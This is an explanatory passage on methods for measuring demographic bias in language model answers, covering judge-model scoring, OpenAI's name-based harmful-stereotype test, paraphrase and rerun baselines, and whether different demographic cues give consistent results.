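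A researcher can have a *judge model*, a second language model, rate each answer separately, for example from 1 to 5 for accuracy. The researcher can then average these ratings for each group, like any other outcome score. Alternatively, the researcher can show the judge both answers and ask which is better. The share of comparisons that one group's answers win is the *win rate*, and 50% means no overall difference. Side-by-side comparison can detect differences too small to change a rating, but the order of the answers can affect the judge's choice.

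A third option is to measure features of the text, such as its length, its sentiment or the number of hedges ("might", "you may want to consider"). Features can reveal differences that cruder outcomes miss. For example, a model that never refuses anyone may still give firm recommendations to some users and hedged ones to others. But whether a feature is good or bad depends on the question, since hedging is appropriate in an answer about an uncertain diagnosis but not in one about simple arithmetic.

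The fourth option uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how far apart two embeddings u and v are is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine distance compares two answers after each has been converted into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The measure takes little compute and works on any text, but it shows only that an answer changed, not that anyone is worse off. It would be the same if the two users traded answers. A larger distance also doesn't reliably mean a more important difference. "Ask for $90,000" and "Ask for $80,000" are nearly identical texts, while two equally good stories about different animals can be far apart. *Unmasking Implicit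 Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) therefore pairs cosine distance, which measures how much a persona changes the answer, with a judge's win rate, which measures whether the answer got better or worse.

Even this combination can miss a stereotype. Take the request for five simple projects for "ece", where ChatGPT suggested engineering projects far more often to Anthony than to Ashley. Each measure would probably treat a pair with one list of each kind as follows:

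| Measure | Likely result when one user gets education projects and the other gets engineering |
|---|---|
| Rating of each answer | Both good, so little difference |
| Choice of the better answer | No consistent winner |
| Text features | Different vocabulary, similar tone and length |
| Embedding distance | Large, whichever user got which list |

To detect the stereotype, the judge has to consider who received which answer. Eloundou and colleagues built their test of ChatGPT around that question.

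### Replaying real requests under different names

The researchers chose names as the cue because a chatbot often has them. ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts from earlier conversations, most commonly the user's name, and at the time of the study ChatGPT had the name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first message of real conversations, dropped messages that revealed the user's name, gender or race, and had the model answer the rest again with different names stored. For gender, they used 15 names for each sex, the most common in US birth records from 1960 to 2023 among names given almost exclusively to that sex. For race, they used 40 women's and 40 men's names for each of four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and White.

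GPT-4o served as the judge. It also sorted about a million messages into 66 tasks, such as "write a cover letter" and "debug code", in nine domains. The results by task cover only about a third of the messages, because the rest fit none of the tasks.

For each pair of answers, the judge sees the request and the two responses but not which name produced which. It chooses one of three verdicts:

- A: giving Response 1 to a woman and Response 2 to a man would be a harmful stereotype.
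- B: giving Response 1 to a man and Response 2 to a woman would be one.
- C: neither would.

In an earlier version of the prompt, the researchers told GPT-4o which response went to which group. It labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often contradicted itself by doing the same after they swapped the groups. The researchers therefore hid the groups. Names inside the responses caused the same problem, so they replaced the names with a placeholder.

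Refusals also made the judge's ratings noisier. A model sometimes refuses one name and not the other by chance, and GPT-4o was likely to rate such pairs as harmful. If a model refuses 1% of the time regardless of the name, about 2% of pairs contain exactly one refusal. If the judge rates all of these pairs as harmful, the ratings in the two directions cancel on average, but it would still take about 80,000 pairs to bring the standard error down to 0.05 percentage points, which is still large compared with an effect of around 0.1%. The researchers therefore removed refusals from the main analysis and compared refusal rates separately.

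### Correcting for the order of the answers

GPT-4o strongly favored verdict A or verdict B regardless of which response came first. To correct for this, Eloundou and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and read the probabilities of the three verdicts. Let p be the probabilities in the first order and q those in the second. Swapping the responses turns verdict A into verdict B, so a judge that reacts only to the content should have p(A) = q(B). The combined probabilities are:

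r(A) ∝ min[p(A), q(B)]

r(B) ∝ min[p(B), q(A)]

r(C) ∝ min[p(C), q(C)]

The symbol ∝ means that the three values are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first order, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in the second. It favors A both times, so it is reacting to the letter rather than the text. The minimums for the three verdicts are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The two stereotype verdicts are equally likely, so they cancel. Taking the minimum means that a verdict counts only to the extent that the judge gives it probability in both orders. Other ways of combining the orders gave similar overall results.

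### The harmful-stereotype score

Only after the judge has given its verdict does the program check which name produced which response. A pair counts as *forward* if the answers match the stereotype the judge described, and as *reverse* if they go the opposite way. The score for a request is:

score = P(forward) − P(reverse)

The *harmful-stereotype score* for a model is the average over all requests. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative if the model's answers go against stereotypes more often than they follow them.

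Subtracting the reverse rate cancels the stereotypes that arise by luck, since these run equally often in both directions. In the "ece" example, the education share was 48% for Ashley and 5% for Anthony. If the researcher draws the two answers independently, the pairs come out like this:

| | Anthony: education (5%) | Anthony: engineering (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ashley: education (48%)** | 2.4%, no stereotype | 45.6%, forward |
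| **Ashley: engineering (52%)** | 2.6%, reverse | 49.4%, no stereotype |

The score is 45.6 − 2.6 = 43 percentage points, which is also the difference between the two education shares, 48 − 5. This is not a coincidence. Let w be the share of education answers for the woman's name and m the share for the man's. If the judge's verdict depends only on which of the two categories each answer falls into, then:

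score = w(1 − m) − m(1 − w) = w − wm − m + wm = w − m

A score built from pairs is therefore an ordinary disparity between two groups. For this one request, a researcher could skip the pairs and count the education answers under each name. The judge model is useful because nobody could list the relevant categories, and decide which group each one is stereotypically associated with, for a million different requests.

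The shortcut works only with two categories. Suppose the model asks which "ece" the user means 80% of the time, whatever the name, and otherwise answers as before. Ashley now gets education projects 9.6% of the time and Anthony 1%, a gap of 8.6 points. If the judge sees no stereotype when one user gets a question and the other gets a list, only 1.8% of pairs are forward and 0.1% are reverse. The score is 1.7 points, a fifth of the gap. The judge counts a pair only if both halves of the stereotype appear in it, which becomes less likely as answers become more varied. A score of 1% in story writing may therefore reflect a larger difference between the answers women and men receive than a score of 1% on a question with two possible answers.

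### What the test found in 2024's models

Eloundou and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all of which OpenAI has since superseded. For GPT-4o mini, the average gender score was a fraction of 1% in every domain. Scores were higher for open-ended writing than for other tasks, and "write a story" had the highest. Of the six models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score.

These scores are small but not just noise. Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o mini's forward rate was about 10 times its reverse rate, whereas the two would be equal if names had no effect. This directional ratio was 2.15 for DeepSeek in emergency triage, although flips were far more common there.

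The later stages of training removed most of the bias that the judge could detect. The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. They used 19 tasks chosen partly because they showed bias, and the finished models' bias scores were about a fifth of the earlier versions' scores. One prompt was "What is 44:4". Before this training, GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa that it was a ratio of adults to infants, and told a user named Anthony that it concerned chromosomes in genetic algorithms. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

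The judge also rated 100,000 responses from GPT-4o mini individually, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and politeness. The differences were below 0.1% between women's and men's names and at most 0.15% between racial groups, and none was significant. This is good evidence against a large gap in average quality, but it provides little evidence about stereotyping.

To find differences they had not chosen in advance, the researchers had GPT-4o read requests seven at a time, with the answers to women's names labeled "Model A" and those to men's names "Model B". It listed recurring differences, merged the duplicates and checked every pair for each one. The researchers kept the differences that stayed significant after a correction for the number tested. Overall, the response to the woman's name used more "layman-friendly" language in 53% of comparisons, and the response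 to the man's name was more technical in 53%. A result of 50% would mean no difference. In career advice, the response to the woman's name had the friendlier tone 53.5% of the time. Stories written for women's names more often had a female main character.

Some of these differences are harmless, and all are small. With tens of thousands of pairs, even a share of 50.8% can be statistically significant. The judge's labels for features such as simple language agreed only weakly with human labels, so the judge's labels are more useful as leads for further tests than as measurements.

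### Checking the judge against people

A judge model's scores depend on how well it recognizes harmful stereotypes. To check this, Eloundou and colleagues had crowd workers from 48 countries rate about 50 pairs of responses for each comparison, with 40 workers rating each pair. They used only requests from public datasets to protect the privacy of ChatGPT users. The workers got essentially the same instructions as the judge, and neither was told which response belonged to which group.

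The table shows the correlation between each judge's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The percentage is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human raters agreed about the direction of the stereotype.

| Judge model | Women and men | Asian and White | Black and White | Hispanic and White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 (90%) | 0.75 (68%) | 0.67 (74%) | 0.34 (42%) |
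| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 (87%) | 0.77 (68%) | 0.66 (46%) | 0.69 (58%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 (88%) | 0.77 (62%) | 0.59 (44%) | 0.34 (42%) |

For gender, GPT-4o's ratings account for about three quarters of the variation in people's ratings (0.86² = 0.74), and both male and female raters tended to agree with GPT-4o. For the Hispanic and White comparison, GPT-4o's ratings account for about 12% of the variation. That correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 50 pairs (95% interval about 0.07 to 0.56).

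The researchers conclude that judges from other companies do not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o does. This is true for gender, but in the Hispanic and White comparison, Llama's correlation with human judgments was twice as high as GPT-4o's. That result more naturally suggests that GPT-4o was the wrong judge for that comparison, or at least that a second judge was worth running.

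The weaker figures limit what the study can establish about race. GPT-4o rated racial stereotypes as less common than gender stereotypes. This could mean that the models treat racial groups more alike, or that the judge misses racial stereotypes that people would notice. GPT-4o may also make the opposite error, since the researchers suspect it is oversensitive to some differences. They advise less confidence in the race results, which are too weak to show that race matters less than gender.

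Even for gender, the high correlation shows only that the judge ranks pairs much as people do. A judge could do that and still call twice as many pairs harmful as people would. When the reported rate is a fraction of 1%, its exact size depends heavily on the judge's threshold for harm. The researchers also favored short requests and responses to save the workers' time. Stories are usually long, so the human check is probably least informative about them, although they had the highest scores and checking them matters most.

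Human ratings are also an imperfect standard for checking a judge model. The judge may flag a stereotype that most raters have never encountered, in which case the disagreement would not be the judge's mistake.

### What a low average leaves out

An average over many tasks can hide a high rate of bias in one of them. The entertainment domain has eight tasks, including riddles, trivia and stories. If stories scored 2% and the other seven tasks 0.05% each, the domain would average about 0.3%, but a parent who uses a chatbot only for bedtime stories would face the 2% rate. Eloundou and colleagues therefore report the most biased tasks separately, and anyone quoting the study should too.

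How much a small score matters also depends on how many requests the chatbot answers. A score of 0.1% means that forward pairs outnumber reverse pairs by one in a thousand, which could add up to many stereotyped answers for a service that handles 100 million requests a day. However, the score assumes that the chatbot knows the user's name, which was true in only about 15% of chats.

Names are also a narrow cue. The researchers acknowledge that people in different groups write differently and ask about different things, and that a chatbot may respond to those differences. Their test cannot detect this because it changes only the name. It is also limited to the first message of a conversation, to English, and to two genders and four racial groups. Other researchers cannot reproduce the main results because the ChatGPT conversations are private, but they can repeat the method on public conversations.

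In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the name with a statement such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." and compared the answers with those for a user who stated only the country. Across 12 tasks, the scores correlated almost perfectly with the name-based ones (0.98). It is less clear which set of scores was higher. The study's text says the scores for stated gender were lower than those for names, but the scales on its chart suggest the opposite, reaching 0.7% for stated gender and 0.25% for names. If the chart is right, testing with names underestimates the bias in responses to users who mention their gender.

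The same experiment included groups that names identify poorly or not at all. The researchers found no significant bias for a non-binary user. For users with a hearing or visual impairment, the scores were mostly small but higher in career advice. For Hindu, Jewish and Muslim users, they were higher in stories. Nobody compared these ratings with human ones, so they need at least as much caution as the race results.

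### The test in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has since turned the method into a routine check and published results in some of its *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. The version in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) differs from the original study in several ways. The user gives a name in the conversation ("Hi, I'm" followed by the name), the model greets the user by name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". The test still uses GPT-4o as the judge, but it covers only gender and uses more than 600 requests that OpenAI selected because GPT-4o mini showed high rates of bias on them.

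The published metric, harm_overall, is the result on these requests divided by 10. OpenAI describes the requests as an order of magnitude harder than ordinary use, which is presumably the reason for the division. Multiplying by 10 recovers the result on the hard requests:

| Model | harm_overall | Result on the hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 10.0% |
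| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 11.2% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's score is within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so its apparent reversal of their improvement may be noise. A rough calculation supports this. If each request had one pair of answers and the judge always gave a firm verdict, the 2.4-point difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. OpenAI does not state how many pairs it used, and more pairs would make the comparison more precise. The scores show no clear trend across the four models.

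GPT-5.5's score of 0.0112 comes from difficult requests and a fixed divisor, so it does not show that 1.1% of ordinary conversations with the model are biased, or that it is worse than the models of 2024, whose averages were below 1%. OpenAI chose the requests for their effect on GPT-4o mini, and they may not be exactly ten times harder for a later model. They could also miss weaknesses that GPT-5.5 has and GPT-4o mini did not. The test is mainly useful for comparing scores obtained with the same requests and the same judge.

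OpenAI justifies using GPT-4o as the judge by citing the earlier comparison with human ratings, but those people rated answers from 2024 models. A newer model may express a stereotype more subtly, for example through a story's plot rather than the heroine's job, and GPT-4o could miss what a careful reader would catch. Repeating the human comparison with recent answers would show whether it does, and would take modest effort, since the original used only about 50 pairs per group.

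OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports the same test, with the same definition, for all three GPT-5.6 models, but gives the scores only in a chart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) omits the bias section, and the main sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) do not cover demographic bias. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but without published scores, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra treats Ashley and Anthony more alike than GPT-5.5 did.

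## Separating a demographic effect from sensitivity to wording

A model may change its answer after almost any edit to a prompt, so a change that follows a gender swap may have nothing to do with gender. Yang and colleagues showed this with 919 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, excluding those where the patient's gender matters. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its diagnosis 14.9% of the time when they swapped every gendered word, and 14.1% of the time when they instead reworded one sentence of the original, changing about as much text.

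Compared with the second figure, the first looks more like a general tendency to react to wording than the serious gender bias it would suggest alone. The remaining difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance (p = 0.27). However, a version with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after rewordings, a significant difference (p = 0.04) that suggests an effect of gender beyond sensitivity to wording.

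Yang and colleagues trace the problem to *treatment variation irrelevance*, an assumption from medical statistics that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. The assumption fails for "weight loss", for example, because dieting, surgery and illness all reduce weight but affect health differently. In a prompt, "female", "she" and "Mrs." are versions of the same treatment. If the model also reacts to how common or how long those words are, "the effect of gender" has no single value.

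A researcher can address sensitivity to wording in three ways: define the edit so narrowly that only one version is possible, try many versions and see whether the result holds, or check that the edit has a larger effect than edits that should not matter. Yang and colleagues chose the third, which requires a control. The three usual controls, from weakest to strongest, are rerunning the same prompt, adding an irrelevant sentence, and paraphrasing.

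### Running the same prompt again

Rerunning a prompt measures the noise floor. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a medical AI agent make six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients, and repeated this ten times. A hosted model labeled Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different answers in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted it. An auditor therefore has to measure the noise floor for the model and decision being tested.

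Setting the temperature to zero only partly solves the problem. It eliminated the disagreement in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a hosted model's repeated responses still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. If the product runs at a higher temperature, testing at zero also means testing a different system from the one people use.

For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues work out exactly how noise and bias combine. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability p₁ for one persona and p₂ for the other. Two runs for the first persona disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), which is that persona's noise floor, and the same formula applies to the second. If the researcher compares one answer for each persona, then:

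expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p₂ − p₁)²

Because the difference is squared, a moderate bias barely raises the flip rate. If the model's answer is "yes" for 50% of men and 60% of women, the noise floors are 50% and 48%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. Only one percentage point of that comes from the bias. So a flip rate close to the noise floor is poor evidence that a model is fair.

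Measuring the noise floor for only one persona can be even more misleading. If 60% of responses to men and 90% of responses to women are "yes", the flip rate is 42%, which is below the men's noise floor of 48% despite the 30-point gap. The women's floor is 18%, so the average floor is 33%. The flip rate exceeds that average by 9 percentage points, or 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 gap.

Free text needs a different version of this control. In *FAIRPAIR*, Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) had models continue prompts such as "John is a man, working as a doctor" and the equivalent about Jane. They then had GPT-3.5 change John to Jane in the continuations of the John prompts, so that every text was about Jane. This step matters because the programs that score text can be biased too. One toxicity classifier rated the same sentence 14% more likely to be toxic when it mentioned a "black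 man" instead of a "white man".

With 100 continuations of each prompt, the method compares three averages. B is the average difference between a text that began as John's and one that began as Jane's. V_John and V_Jane are the average differences between two texts from the same prompt. The difference can be in sentiment or in the words used. The score is:

F = B² / (V_John × V_Jane)

A score of 1 means that changing the name made no more difference than running the prompt again. Six models, from GPT-2 to InstructGPT, scored between 1.00 and 1.09. Most of these differences were statistically significant. They may reflect a difference in topics, since the models wrote more about technology and finance for John and more about family and hobbies for Jane. But Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues used only one name for each gender and did not test harmless rewordings, so their scores cannot separate a reaction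 to women from a reaction to the word "Jane".

### Adding a sentence or paraphrasing

Rerunning a prompt shows how much a model's answers vary when nothing changes, but not how much they vary when an irrelevant detail changes. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) swapped the order of two answer options in multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some models changed up to 73% of their choices, even at a temperature of zero.

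The second control therefore adds an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt. For medical cases, Yang and colleagues used "A family member came with me to the appointment." This control is easy to apply and repeat, but the added sentence may itself affect the response, and it may change much more or less of the prompt than the edit being tested.

The third control, the *paraphrase baseline*, measures how much answers change when the researcher rewords the prompt without altering its meaning or the persona. In one case, a 28-year-old woman reports a "somewhat intense ache" in her arms after sneezing. Swapping her gender changes one of the text's 58 tokens, so the matching paraphrase also changes one, from "somewhat" to "fairly".

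The demographic edit and the neutral edit it is compared with must be similar in size, because larger edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues had a small Llama model decide whether patients could look after themselves at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A gender swap that changes 3% of a text would therefore seem to have little effect compared with a paraphrase that changes 20%, even if the model reacted to gender. A demographic edit that heavily rewrites the text would seem to have a large effect if the neutral edit only added a sentence.

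### The test step by step

Yang and colleagues applied their test to an earlier study. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) edited the gender or the style of patient descriptions. They asked four models and 36 medical students whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should see a doctor, and whether they needed resources such as a lab test or a specialist. They concluded that the models were more sensitive to gender and style than the humans, but they had no control for meaningless edits.

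Yang and colleagues took 100 of the descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. Make the edit under test. There were four: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding colorful language such as "wow" and "really".
2. Calculate the share of tokens that the edit changed.
3. Have another model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original and change the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts all miss, keep the closest one that changes less than the target.
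4. Ask the model under test the same question about the original, the edited version and the paraphrase.
5. For each description, measure how far the edit moved the answer from the original and subtract how far the paraphrase moved it.
6. Test whether the average result is above zero.
7. Correct for the number of tests. With four edits and three questions, the p-value has to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

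They repeated this with five measures. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) compare the model's answer probabilities. The other three use only the final answers: the flip rate, mutual information (how well the answers to the original predict the answers to the edited version) and a correlation coefficient, φ. These three each give one number for the whole dataset, so step 6 uses a bootstrap that resamples each description together with its edit and paraphrase.

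Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant. All five were for colorful language on the smaller model, and none was for gender. Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with reruns, using ten answers to each prompt. The table counts the combinations of question and model in which each edit had a significantly larger effect than the control:

| Edit | Larger effect than rerunning | Larger effect than a matched paraphrase |
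|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Hedges added | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colorful language added | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **Total** | **14 of 24** | **2 of 24** |

Of the 14 effects that exceeded sampling noise, 12 did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. A researcher who used only reruns as a control would have reported that the larger model was sensitive to gender on two out of three questions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop from 14 effects to 2 may be due to the two comparisons using different statistics, since the paraphrase test is more demanding.

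The paraphrases matched the gender edits closely in size, with 98% within the tolerance. They matched poorly for hedges and colorful language, where the edits often rewrote more than half of the text. Most of those paraphrases changed too little of the text, which made it easier for the edits to have a larger effect on the responses than the paraphrases did. The finding that hedges did not have a larger effect is therefore fairly convincing, but the finding that colorful language did is less so.

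These results cast doubt on the claim that the models reacted to gender in particular. They do not refute the comparison with humans, because nobody tested the medical students on paraphrases. Models could still be less consistent than clinicians for reasons unrelated to gender.

### Checking that the test works

A test that almost never finds an effect may be too strict. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, compared with 3% and 0% for paraphrases. This is reassuring, but any usable test should detect an effect that large.

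As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which should not affect the response. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect. KL was barely significant (p = 0.046), which is unremarkable when testing five measures.

They also used a simulation to see which measures could detect a moderate effect. They took the Llama models' real log-odds of "yes" for each question, then added random noise to represent a paraphrase and extra noise to represent the edit under test. In a typical case with moderate extra noise, JSD and KL detected it almost every time, while the flip rate, mutual information and φ detected it little more often than the 5% expected by chance. Without the extra noise, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

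The gap arises mainly because the three weaker measures discard information. When asked whether patients needed tests or other resources, the smaller model said "yes" for 99 of the 100. Hardly any edit could flip those answers, so mutual information and φ never detected anything, even though the edits still changed the probabilities behind the answers.

However, the simulated effect was as likely to raise the log-odds as to lower them, so the simulation shows which measures best detect extra variability. It does not show how well they detect a consistent shift for or against one group, which is usually what matters most in a bias test.

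### How much a null result rules out

With 100 patients, the test could miss quite large effects, so failing to find a difference between gender swaps and paraphrases does not show that a model is unbiased. If gender swaps and paraphrases each flip about 5% of answers independently, the difference between their flip rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Gender swaps would then have to flip about 8 percentage points more answers than paraphrases to pass the corrected threshold. The largest excess Yang and colleagues observed for a gender edit was 1 point. The MedQA test was larger, but its results for the smaller model are still compatible with an excess of about 3 points.

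Paraphrases can also change the meaning, which makes the baseline too high and the test too strict. Yang and colleagues warn of this. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 paraphrased the sneezing patient's message to match a long, colorful rewrite. It added a description of the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and a question about whether it was urgent. A doctor could reasonably respond differently to that version. The risk is much smaller for gender swaps, whose paraphrases often change only a word or two.

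A study can make a null result more informative by reporting which effects it rules out. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* does this for 24 configurations of 17 models, which assessed the same patients under eight combinations of race and sex. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer more often than rerunning the prompt did, but by a median of only 0.5 percentage points. The researchers then ran *equivalence tests*. In such a test, researchers set a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, and call two groups equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it.

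On Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were within a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 170 of 238 differences in offering an opioid were within 5 percentage points. The study is therefore good evidence against bias in these models' pain ratings, and weaker evidence about their prescriptions. It also reports the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error. Any audit can calculate this figure, and a null result is hard to interpret without it.

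### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

The change in an outcome score after a gender swap has three parts:

change = effect of gender + effect of the particular words used for gender + random reaction to the edit

The flip rate, JSD and KL ignore direction, so all three parts increase them. In a signed average, the random reactions tend to cancel as the number of questions grows because they point in different directions, but the other two parts remain.

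In the professor-or-nurse test, gender swaps flipped barely more of Qwen3-32B's answers than paraphrases did, but they clearly shifted the log-odds of "professor". When Yang and colleagues used an added sentence as the control instead of paraphrases, the excess flip rate (gender swaps minus control) fell from 0.7 to 0.3 percentage points and was no longer clearly significant, but the shift in log-odds stayed at −0.49. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, Qwen3-8B's excess flip rate was not significant (p = 0.09), but its log-odds shift of −0.55 was highly significant.

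This distinction weakens the most striking re-analysis. Yang and colleagues also tested the two Llama models on the 70 decisions in Discrim-Eval, comparing 14 attribute values with a 60-year-old white man. For the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, and the increases for the other three racial groups were 0.69 to 0.89. Yet none of the 14 comparisons differed significantly from paraphrasing.

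All of those tests ignored the direction of the change. Suppose, as an extreme example, that describing someone as Black raised the log-odds by exactly 1 in all 70 decisions, while paraphrasing raised them by 1 in half of the decisions and lowered them by 1 in the other half. An unsigned test could find no difference between the two edits because they change the answers by similar amounts, even though the race effect is a consistent preference and the paraphrasing effect averages zero. Yang and colleagues reasonably describe their result as a failure to distinguish the race effect from paraphrasing. It does not show that the race effect is random, and a signed test on the same data would be more informative.

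The dataset also makes a real effect harder to detect. Christian and Mazor found that nearly all of these prompts differ in more than the cue. The paraphrases had to match the total number of changed tokens, including the accidental ones, so any reaction to race was measured against more noise.

Signed tests can miss real effects, because effects in opposite directions also cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a model whose probability of "yes" was 10 percentage points higher for one group in every case. McNemar's test detected this shift 44% of the time with 100 cases and 94% of the time with 300. When the shift favored one group in half of the cases and the other group in the rest, the test detected it only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. The flip rate was about the same in both simulations.

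### When wording shifts the average

The effects of wording do not always cancel out. In another re-analysis, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, the Q-Pain cases and compared how likely it was to deny treatment to patients of different races and genders. After correction, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, but so were 18 of 28 comparisons between a prompt and its paraphrase. Adding the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed" had a significant effect for all eight groups. These tests did take direction into account, so the rewordings must have shifted the model's answers consistently in one direction.

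Yang and colleagues note that four of the five significant group differences came with a significant paraphrase effect, and suggest that the apparent racial bias may largely be sensitivity to wording. That is plausible for such an old and erratic model. But two significant effects can differ in size, so the better test is whether the group difference is larger than the paraphrase effect.

Swapping in both directions reduces this problem. In the occupation test, half of the swaps changed men to women and half changed women to men. If paraphrasing raises the log-odds of "professor" by the same amount in every biography, that shift cancels when the researcher subtracts one half from the other. In a follow-up with Q-Pain, all the swaps went from White to another race, so such a shift would not cancel. For Qwen3-8B, the estimated effect of changing a White patient to an Asian one was −0.11 in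 log-odds when the control was a paraphrase and +0.32 when it was an added sentence. Changing the control reversed the sign, though neither estimate was significant.

Even two-way swaps leave the effect of the cue's own words mixed with the effect of gender, and more questions or reruns would only measure the combination more precisely. A paraphrase baseline does not solve this either, because it rewords the rest of the prompt and leaves the cue alone. The best control depends on the measure:

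| Measure | What can be mistaken for a demographic effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, JSD, KL | Sampling noise and reactions to any edit | Reruns for both personas, and paraphrases of matched size |
| Mean signed difference, regression coefficient, group disparity | A consistent reaction to the words of the cue | Several names or phrasings for each attribute value, and swaps in both directions |

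Bellibatlu and colleagues propose two further controls that replace the demographic description itself. One substitutes a real but medically irrelevant personal detail, and the other substitutes an invented nationality to test whether the model reacts to rare words. They would treat a disparity as credible only if it exceeds the effects of both controls and of rerunning the same prompt. Their trial, with four patients and one run per version, was too small to show how well this works. Repeating an identical description changed 5 of 24 decisions, and the demographic change with the largest effect changed 6.

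## Whether different cues for the same group give the same result

An auditor who gives users Black and White names and then reports a racial gap is assuming that another cue for race would have given the same result. On this assumption, a name, an explicit statement, a dialect and an earlier conversation all measure the model's response to the group. A paraphrase baseline cannot show whether the assumption is true.

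A measurement has *construct validity* if it captures the concept it is meant to capture. Tonneau and colleagues test demographic cues against two criteria that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. *Convergent validity* requires different cues for the same group, such as the name Tyrone and a statement that the user is Black, to change the model's answers in similar ways. *Discriminant validity* requires the same kind of cue to change the answers differently for different groups, so the names Tyrone and Todd should have different effects.

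If a model responds to race, an explicit statement of the user's race and a name associated with that race should shift its responses in the same direction. The name should have a smaller effect because it only makes one race more likely.

### Six cues and ten personas

Weeber and colleagues compared six cues. Four were a name or an explicit statement, in either the user's message or the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts). The other two were earlier conversations, written by either a real person or a language model. Each of the ten personas had only one specified attribute, which was gender for three of them, race or ethnicity for four and age group for three.

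Seven models, including GPT-4o mini, answered 1,666 questions: 500 from Kearney and colleagues, 500 medical claims to label true or false, 500 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 166 requests to write about political issues. Including the no-cue baseline, the models gave 10.5 million answers.

Results under different cues had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, higher than the 0.68 to 0.88 between different models. The choice of cue therefore seems to matter little.

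The gaps between personas suggest that different cues for the same group can give different results. Weeber and colleagues studied three attributes across eight tasks, counting Kearney and colleagues' five topics separately, which makes 24 combinations. They used analysis of variance to check each one for significant gaps. They found gaps in 1 combination when the system prompt gave a name, in 9 when the cue was a real conversation, and in 20 when the user stated the attribute. The other three cues fell in between. Another cue produced exactly the same set of significant gaps in only 2 of the 9 combinations where real conversations produced gaps. In 12 of the 15 combinations where real conversations produced no gaps, at least one other cue did.

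The table shows four of the gaps, averaged over the seven models. Bold marks the significant ones.

| Cue | Recommended salary, 55 and over minus 18–34 | Told to seek medical care, 55 and over minus 18–34 | Told to seek medical care, Black minus White | Agreement with Reddit's verdict, Black minus White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User states the attribute | **$7,849** | **13.1 points** | **8.9 points** | **−4.0 points** |
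| System prompt states it | **$5,286** | **10.5 points** | **5.3 points** | **−1.1 points** |
| User gives a name | $58 | 0.2 points | −0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| System prompt gives a name | $78 | 0.8 points | 0.2 points | −0.1 points |
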